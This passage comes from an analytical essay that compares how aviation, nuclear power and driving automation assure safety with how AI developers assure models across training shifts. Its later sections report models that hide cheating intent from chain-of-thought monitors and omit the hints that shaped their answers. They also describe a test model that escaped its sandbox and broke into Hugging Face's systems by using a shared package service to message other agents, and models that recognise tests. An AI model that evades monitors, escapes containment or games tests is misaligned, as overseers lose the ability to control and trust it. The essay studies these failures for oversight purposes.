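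| Driver automation in the US | 2015 | None before sale | None | 11 so far | Crashes, which led only to recalls |
| Level 3 driving in Europe | 2022 | Low speeds on motorways | 2021 | 0 | Committee work |

The A320's lag is an upper limit because the FAA could move individual subjects into its general rules before 2024. The lag for separately written programs starts with the A320, although Swedish railways used them earlier, and the lag for new programming methods starts with DO-178B. The lag for American reactors starts with the first applications, and the lag for Canadian reactors would be longer if it ran until the method had been proved at Darlington. Learned perception's lag runs from Waymo's driverless taxis to a provisional ISO specification. No American regulator requires that specification, so by the strict definition of a general method this lag has not ended.

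Accidents led to only one of the general methods, the rule on crew error, and Europe adopted it 13 years after the Nagoya crash. The lag was five years in Canada and 36 for the A320. Ontario Hydro had a finished power station that it could not start until the regulator was satisfied, so it had a strong reason to help develop a method. Airbus, by contrast, could sell A320s once it had met the special conditions. A stopgap that works well may therefore lengthen the lag by removing the pressure to replace it.

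### Five kinds of stopgap

| Stopgap | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for one design | The A320's special conditions, the Dutch exemption for Tesla | Every new design needs its own negotiation |
| A backup in the old technology | Hard-wired logic at Sizewell B, the A320's mechanical rudder and pitch trim | The old equipment may not be able to do the whole job |
| Restricted use | Drive Pilot in slow motorway traffic, small production series in the EU | Use in easy conditions gives little evidence about hard ones |
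| Weaker claims for the new part | A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for Sizewell B's software | Something else has to make up the difference |
| Monitoring after release | Reliability reports on the A320, American crash reports | The public bears the risk while the data accumulate |

A rough formula shows how they fit together:

dangerous failures per year ≈ hours of use × P(new part fails in an hour) × P(backup fails too)

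Restricting use lowers the number of hours and can also make each failure less harmful. A good backup lowers the last probability, so a regulator can accept a weaker claim for the new part. Monitoring changes none of these quantities, but it can reveal errors in their estimates. Special conditions can combine several stopgaps, as those for the A320 did.

A car's perception system has no older machine as a backup, because drivers recognised pedestrians before computers did. A Level 2 system therefore relies on the driver, who may pay less attention as the system improves. Boeing also relied on people, assuming that pilots would start to counter MCAS within about three seconds. In both cases, people often reacted more slowly than the manufacturer needed.

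Flight deck automation and American driver automation had no effective stopgap. For automated cockpits, regulators had a loosely worded condition on the A320's thrust levers but no general way to deal with crew confusion. American driver automation went on sale with no outside check. Besides the two Teslas that drove under trucks, Macrae (2021) lists one that drifted out of its lane on Autopilot in March 2018 and hit a barrier, killing the driver. Nobody can show that a stopgap would have prevented these deaths, but some later remedies, such as stricter checks on drivers' attention, were simple enough for a regulator to have required from the start.

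### Why airliners are safer than tests can show

Airliners are safer than anyone could have demonstrated before they flew. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes this puzzle and offers an explanation.

Engineers usually learn how reliable something is by using it. An army can count how often its rifles jam. But a regulator has to judge an airliner before it carries passengers, so it relies on tests of the parts and a calculation of how reliable the whole airliner is, given its redundancy.

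That calculation is only as reliable as the tests, and a test has to resemble real use in every way that matters. Nobody can be sure they have listed all those ways. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast they should be moving.

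Small mismatches like these hardly matter for most products, but they matter more as the reliability target gets stricter. Downer calls this tightening the "march of nines" in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Engineers who want a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours have to anticipate whatever might happen in 10,000 hours. Each further nine, such as going from 99.99% to 99.999%, means anticipating circumstances ten times rarer.

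The service record of airliners broadly agrees with predictions of one failure in a billion hours. Downer cites a calculation that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash. Yet Downer concludes that such predictions should be worthless. By the same reasoning, new airliners should also be unreliable, since designers need the same knowledge to prevent failures as regulators need to predict them.

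He argues that regulators really rely on how earlier airliners performed, not on the tests. They check that the changes will not make things worse and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old. This works because manufacturers change proven designs only in small steps, a practice he calls design stability. It also requires a huge amount of service experience, because rare failures appear only after many hours of flying.

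These two conditions are enough to predict that the next airliner will be as safe as the last. Making it safer requires a third condition: the industry must study its failures and correct the design. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress fractures had started at the corners of their rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Downer points out that such lessons tend to be very specific, so a manufacturer that changes the design too much loses their benefit.

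If he is right, the industry learned over about seventy years how reliable one kind of aircraft is, but not how to predict the reliability of complicated machines in general.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde is Downer's main test case because it broke with the usual design. Flying at twice the speed of other airliners required a different wing, which made the aircraft land at a steep angle. That angle required unusual landing gear and a nose that could be lowered so the pilots could see the runway. The heat and altitude of supersonic flight required new alloys and a new approach to cabin pressure.

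By Downer's count, only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. One crashed, near Paris in July 2000. He puts the number of Boeing 737 flights over the same period at 232 million. If the 737 had crashed as often per flight as Concorde, the number of crashes would have been

232,000,000 / 50,000 = 4,640

Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, and that regulators should have refused to certify it.

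A single crash cannot establish a rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash in 2 million flights to one in 9,000. But if Concorde's true rate had been one in a million, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 5%. The evidence therefore favours Downer, although it comes from one aircraft type and one accident.

Reactors lack both stable designs and long experience. Downer calculates that even if the roughly 400 reactors operating in 2011 had all run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be about ten times too few to confirm the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ in type and generation, and builders adapt each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that those designs revealed little about other plants. Downer replies that, by the same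 reasoning, accident-free years at some plants are weak evidence that others are safe.

He cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years. For 400 reactors, that would mean one about every

3,000 / 400 = 7.5 years

His criticism applies less to Britain's reactor software, because the reliability claimed for it is modest enough to test. But no service record could confirm the much higher reliability claimed for the software and its backup together.

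Cars accumulate a lot of experience on the road, but their technology changes rapidly. Downer's argument suggests that a safety record like Waymo's loses some of its value as evidence with every major software update.

### Experience, diligence and culture

Like Downer, Rushby credits slow change and the careful study of accidents, but also sound standards and the safety culture of the companies that diligently apply them. He sees an argument for letting manufacturers' employees do much of the FAA's checking, since they may know a system better than an outside inspector would.

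The 737 MAX helps to separate these explanations, because its stable design was not enough to make it safe without diligence. It was a version of a 1967 design with an extensive service record, so on design stability alone it should have been one of the safest new airliners. But two of them crashed because of MCAS, a new function that Boeing had assessed badly.

Downer's essay on Boeing brings the two accounts closer together. It concerns a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because its bolts were missing. Downer thinks a mistake this basic may point to a decline in Boeing's culture. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but they can never define "light modification" perfectly. Design stability therefore depends on managers who will give up a profitable change even when no calculation shows it is dangerous.

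Design stability alone cannot explain what Rushby considers the most significant recent advance in aircraft safety, enhanced ground proximity warnings. This software has largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, which used to account for half of all aviation deaths. The warnings were new, but manufacturers could add them without changing how the aircraft flew, and they addressed a danger that investigators already understood well.

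*Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, 2023) emphasises the knowledge of experienced engineers. On one airliner, an overflowing galley sink flooded all four of the devices that controlled the generators, because they sat close together underneath it. Someone who knows that story may check a very different machine for a single hazard that could disable several parts at once. Such expertise could therefore transfer between designs better than Downer expects. But the paper also warns that a system can be too new for experts' knowledge to cover. It recommends introducing new systems gradually, in settings that can tolerate failures, and sharing accident findings even with competitors.

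### Leveson's systems view

Nancy Leveson, who carried out the missile-program experiment with John Knight, rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that a system is safe if it is reliable enough. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft extended its legs, sensors produced false signals. The software was written to treat such signals as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

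Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Lawmakers, regulators, managers, operators and computers each limit what happens at the level below and need accurate feedback from it. After Ontario stopped using a government laboratory to test drinking water, private companies did the testing but did not have to report contamination to the responsible ministries. The loss of that feedback contributed to an outbreak that made 2,400 people ill and killed seven.

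Leveson (2026) applies this view to aviation's record in *Safety-III*, a paper mainly about healthcare. She credits the fall in accidents to changes across the whole air transport system, many of them in organisations rather than aircraft. She also considers past success weak evidence of safety. A long run without accidents does not reduce the risk and can increase it by making people overconfident. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine worked hundreds of times before a change in operators' habits exposed a design flaw and it gave a patient a massive overdose.

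This seems to contradict Downer's reliance on service history, but he also thinks that experience loses value when a design or its use changes. The two sides disagree more about analysis. Downer doubts that engineers can foresee the rarest failures. Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers can often prevent or limit the harm without foreseeing every cause. A ship carries lifeboats even though nobody can list all the ways it might sink. Similarly, the repaired MCAS software can no longer move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract, whatever triggers it.

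The crash in Tempe supports Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability, since the car reported no failed part. Her explanation of aviation's record is harder to test, because the industry improved its aircraft, training and traffic control over the same decades. One of her examples, air traffic control, also fits Downer's account. Dulac and colleagues attribute its safety to its separate sectors and the wide spacing between aircraft, but they also say it had stayed essentially the same for 30 years.

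Regulators have begun to examine her methods. In 2024 the FAA published an evaluation of STPA, a hazard analysis method based on her model. Experts from several aviation authorities and NASA found both benefits and limitations.

### Whether fly-by-wire and composites were radical changes

One objection to Downer is that airliners have changed radically. Fly-by-wire replaced the mechanical link between pilot and control surfaces, and composites replaced much of the metal in the structure. According to the textbook *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation*, metal aircraft became safe through trial and error, and very little of the resulting knowledge applies to composites. Downer himself cites research in which many aviation engineers described the move to composites as radical.

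He replies that both technologies had flown on military aircraft for decades before manufacturers used them in airliners. Manufacturers waited even though both promised to save weight and fuel. In his view, engineers who call such a cautious step radical only show how conservative their industry is.

The military record shows that these technologies were not untried, but it cannot show that they met the airliner requirement. Suppose that 1,000 military jets each flew 300 hours a year for 20 years, a total of 6 million hours, without a single failure of their electronic controls. By the test-time formula, that would support a failure rate of

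3 / 6,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

with 95% confidence, which is 500 times the limit for airliners. Downer also says that military aircraft are far less reliable than civil ones. The FAA must therefore have relied on something more than service history when it certified the A320.

Some of that knowledge came from Concorde, whose electrical controls Aerospatiale had designed before it worked on the A320. So Concorde, which Downer presents as a break with tradition, was also a step towards a successful airliner. His theory lacks an independent measure of how much a design has changed, which makes it easy to call the successes gradual and the failures radical.

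The A320's early years offer some support for his view. A list from the University of Bielefeld includes fatal A320 accidents at Habsheim, Bangalore, Strasbourg and Warsaw. The Boeing 757, which was not fly-by-wire, had no fatal accident until late 1995, well over a decade after it entered service. The numbers are small, and the list does not attribute the crashes to fly-by-wire. At Strasbourg the suspected problem was the display, not the computers that moved the control surfaces. But some problems with a new kind of cockpit would probably appear only in service.

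### Whether the delays did harm

When companies had to wait for assurance, the clearest harm was financial. Ontario Hydro paid heavily for the delay at Darlington, and American nuclear plants kept maintaining ageing analogue equipment. Nobody has shown that either delay injured anyone. Delay could lead to more deaths when the technology often prevents accidents, as with automatic emergency braking or a driverless taxi as good as Waymo's. Trained networks in aircraft might offer similar benefits, but there is still no method for assuring the most critical uses, so there is no record from which to estimate those benefits.

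Where deployment did not wait, the length of the lag is a poor guide to the harm. The A320's controls have one of the longest lags in the table, but in 2011, 23 years after the aircraft's certification, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. American driver automation has a much shorter lag so far, but NHTSA has reviewed hundreds of crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, some of them fatal. The FAA had examined the A320's controls before passengers used them, whereas no regulator had examined Autopilot before it went on sale.

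Of the nine cases, the human factors rules best support the claim that a lag led to deaths. A rule on crew error in the 1980s would have given regulators grounds to reject the Strasbourg display, which somebody had already questioned. It might also have led to better tests of MCAS, since Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, a year before the American rule took effect. But Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed accepted industry guidance, and regulators could have approved the same design under a rule that let manufacturers use that guidance.

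## Where the comparison with AI training shifts holds and fails

AI developers check new models with methods they developed on earlier ones. A training shift, a change in the main way they train models, can make a model much more capable before anyone has confirmed that those methods still work. The developer might then release the model, or use it internally, based on evidence mostly about earlier models.

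The clearest recent shift in AI training is that developers now train models to reason. Until 2024, large language models got most of their ability from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then used a smaller amount of further training to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. In this method, a model works through many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers.

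### What reinforcement learning did to existing checks

The written reasoning gave developers a new way to supervise models, because a monitor could search it for signs of cheating. But training mainly rewards the final answer, so the reasoning may not accurately record how the model reached that answer.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had learned to cheat at programming, for example by making a program quit before its tests ran. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) reports that a monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the models' reasoning, and 60% when it saw only their actions and outputs. The researchers then penalised a model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning.

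*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Using a hint takes little reasoning, so a complicated plan might be harder to hide. Still, a developer who changes a model's training has to test again how much its written reasoning reveals before relying on it as a safety check.

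OpenAI now evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures.

Reinforcement learning also makes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, less useful. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in how well they write code or solve scientific problems, and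 a limit on loss alone would not account for that difference.

### Where the older cases apply

Safety evidence for AI applies to a particular kind of system, as it did for aircraft with mechanical controls. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Most of the text dated from December 2023, nine months before o1. However, the rewrite followed a security breach and signs that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. The example therefore shows capability outgrowing a set of checks, but it doesn't single out reinforcement learning as the cause.

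The breach happened in July 2026, during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model's hacking ability. The model got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the test (copies of a model working on tasks) isolated from each other and from the internet, but they could all write to one internal service that supplied software packages. 日本時事新聞 reports that they used this service both to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. In a reactor, engineers would call this a common-cause failure, because one shared part helped to defeat the barriers. Adding more AI monitors may help less than adding the same number of independent ones would, since programs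 written by different companies' models also share mistakes.

Tests cannot show that catastrophes are rare, either. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety argument in which a model must have less than a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the test-time formula, confirming that with 95% confidence would take

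3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years

of operation without such an event. Developers instead test for something that would have to come first, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. They then have to infer the risk of catastrophe from the result, and no test confirms that inference.

### Speed, specifications and backups

New generations of airliner arrive 10 or 20 years apart, while leading AI developers release new models every few months. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to an outside analysis reported by AP (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

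Standards committees work much more slowly. Aviation's committee on machine learning has been working since 2019, and its first standard will not cover reinforcement learning. If training shifts came every two years, a method that took five years to settle, as one did for Canada's reactors, would arrive at least two shifts late.

Most new models, though, are improved versions of a known recipe rather than training shifts, so they are closer to a new variant of the 737 than to Concorde. A developer could reasonably reuse some safety evidence from an earlier model if it could show that the change was small. But similarity is hard to measure even for ordinary software, and harder for trained networks.

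Nobody can fully specify what a language model should do, because its users ask for things its developer never considered. Carmakers cannot anticipate everything pedestrians will do either, but they know that the task is driving. AI developers can specify containment more precisely than good behaviour. For example, "The model must not connect to the internet during training" is easy to state and fairly easy to check.

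Because people can use AI models for so many purposes, developers also can't get much of the protection that Europe got by limiting Mercedes' Drive Pilot to slow motorway traffic. Buhl and colleagues' sketch assumes that anyone with a free account can use the model. Developers can still restrict particular abilities, however. OpenAI, for example, offers some of its strongest biology and cyber defence tools only to users it has vetted.

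No older machine can take over from a language model, but unlike an airliner in flight, a model can often be stopped safely. Stopping one during training harms nobody. OpenAI has built a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give the order. In September 2026 a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. Stopping models will also become more disruptive as hospitals, companies and governments come to depend on them.

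The comparison's greater weakness is that a model can work against its own backup. In older machines, engineers can usually assume that a backup's chance of failing depends only on the backup. At Sizewell B, more sophisticated software did not make a relay more likely to stick. But a model that is better at hacking is more likely to get out of the same sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A training shift could therefore make both a dangerous failure and the failure of its backup more likely. OpenAI tries to keep up by having teams of its strongest models attack the containment.

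### Models that recognise tests

Regulators have already dealt with machines that behaved differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction q of realistic situations, but recognises a fraction r of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour at the rate

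observed rate = q × (1 − r)

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the test-time formula gives an observed rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, the true rate could be

0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.01

or one in 100. If it recognised them all, no number of tests would help. The calculation assumes that the tests it missed were typical of the rest, and in practice nobody knows r exactly.

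Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to make a test indistinguishable from normal work. OpenAI replays records of its employees' programming sessions to see how a new model behaves in them. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training guidelines, the company also wants developers to track whether a model changes its behaviour when it detects that it is being tested.

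### Learning from accidents

Aviation became safer partly by investigating crashes, each of which destroyed one or two aircraft. If an AI system could kill thousands of people, nobody could accept the first accident as a lesson. Ordinary risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that this is difficult to apply to human extinction, because the severity seems infinite and even a negligible probability looks unacceptable.

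Smaller incidents can provide some of the lessons, as they did for the FAA's human factors team. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. OpenAI then changed its containment, but another model still found a limited way onto the internet in September. These lessons help most when the next failure resembles the last one, and a training shift makes that less likely.

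### What is easier for AI

Testing is cheap. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, with no fuel, pilots or prototypes, and record everything they do. Three million clean tests would support a failure rate of one in a million per conversation, if the tests resembled real use. But AI services are also used on a scale that no reactor is. With 100 million conversations a day, a service that just met this limit would still have

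100,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 100 failures a day

That may be tolerable for a rude answer but not for help with a biological weapon. The same volume of use lets a developer find common faults quickly.

Correction is also fast. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, which is quicker than Tesla's updates and far quicker than modifying a reactor. It can't do this for models whose weights anyone can download. An update can also introduce a fault, as Airbus believes its L104 software did, so the developer has to repeat its tests after each change.

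AI can also take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote mathematical proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Experts used to need years to write proofs like these. Because Claude's proofs are about the compiled code, nobody has to show that this code matches the source, as Sizewell B's assessors had to. People also don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since a much simpler program can check each line.

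EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those limits, the programs will not crash or misuse memory, but a library could still compute the wrong answer.

Proofs of this kind could strengthen the ordinary software that confines a model, such as sandboxes and network filters, but only if somebody specified the right property to prove. A proof that OpenAI's package service could not crash would not have stopped agents from leaving messages in it. The proofs also don't show what a trained network will do. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to have trouble with trained networks, since the usefulness of these methods is disputed even for much simpler software.

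### Borrowing the safety case

With no agreed standard, AI developers and governments turned to the safety case. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe.

One example of a safety case uses an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Experts first choose which abilities would be dangerous, and evaluations then show that the model lacks them. The safety case allows for some later improvement, such as a year of better prompting and tools. Once the model has improved by that much, the developer has to write a new safety case. This could catch a training shift, but only if someone measures the model's abilities again after the new training.

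By 2026 the inability argument, that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, was becoming unusable for some risks. OpenAI, for example, said that Astra may have reached a critical level of hacking ability. A developer in that position has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to make such arguments reliably.

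In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compared AI companies' plans with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. They thought the companies drew the boundaries of the system too narrowly and did not explain well enough which risks were tolerable. A case about the model alone would leave out the package service, for example. They also found that the methods lacked theories to justify confidence in a model's behaviour. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software, and Bloomfield and Rushby warned that everyday techniques cannot simply be scaled up to provide it.

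Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but not enough of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers start arguing for a system's safety when they start designing it, and they maintain that argument until the system is retired. In AI safety cases, researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an airliner, Feakins and colleagues point out, is not considered safe merely because it didn't crash during testing.

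They also found gaps in the arguments. One template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with test results alone, without showing why those results are enough. Other researchers implied that a company's culture matters only for weak models, but Feakins and colleagues suspect it matters more for powerful ones.

Their criticism applies especially to training shifts. A developer chooses a new training method long before release, so an argument written at the end comes too late to influence the choice. Starting the argument earlier would not supply the missing evidence, though. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%, but nobody can yet convert a figure like that into a yearly chance of catastrophe.

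Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases are useful at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The worry is that people who set out to argue for a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to reject it. Feakins and colleagues reply that this happens with badly made safety cases, and that a good one organises the search for evidence. Both could be right, because the Nimrod aircraft had a worthless safety case in an industry that had used them for years.

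In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addressed some of these criticisms by proposing structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, well before release. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under the proposal, a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time.

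The dissenting report is a sensible defence against the problem Greenblatt describes. But the reviewers are the company's own executives. At Sizewell B, a separate company checked the software, and a government regulator decided whether the reactor could run.

### Oversight in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows a model through research, use by staff and public release. Several of its measures correspond to stopgaps from the older industries:

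| Stopgap | OpenAI's version | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | Training without internet access | Staff and the public later use the model far more widely |
| Backup | Sandboxes, blocking filters and the halting system | A more capable model is more likely to get around them |
| Weaker claims for the new part | No reliance on good behaviour alone during research | More reliance on it after release |
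| Monitoring | Review of all use of frontier models in research and by staff, and investigations after release | OpenAI sees most of the evidence first |

No regulator writes special conditions for a single AI model, as the FAA did for the A320.

Sizewell B's hard-wired backup was in place whenever the reactor ran, whereas OpenAI's containment is strongest during research, before staff begin using a model. Once they do, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour. There is a reason for the change, since the model has passed more tests by then, but it makes the quality of those tests much more important.

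Monitoring now takes a lot of computing. Constantin reports that one new system examines every token (piece of text) a model processes and uses about 20% extra computing. It reads the network's internal activity, which gives OpenAI some protection if the model's written reasoning is misleading.

Outsiders still see only part of the evidence. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal. Aviation regulators also keep manufacturers' secrets, but they can refuse to certify an aircraft, and METR has no such power.

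Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. Europe's oversight of these models is therefore closer to how the United States regulates cars than to how Europe does. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI.

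The legal definition of a "frontier" model in California's law also depends on one way of training. It covers a model only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations, however capable the model is. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used less computing than that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

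Several American proposals draw on older industries. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants AI regulated like nuclear power, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before each release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside the companies and hazard levels for models, based on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. These levels would need the same care as California's threshold, since an outdated test could put a new kind of model in the wrong level.

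According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major proposals before it in early December and had passed none. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as Europe does for cars. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.
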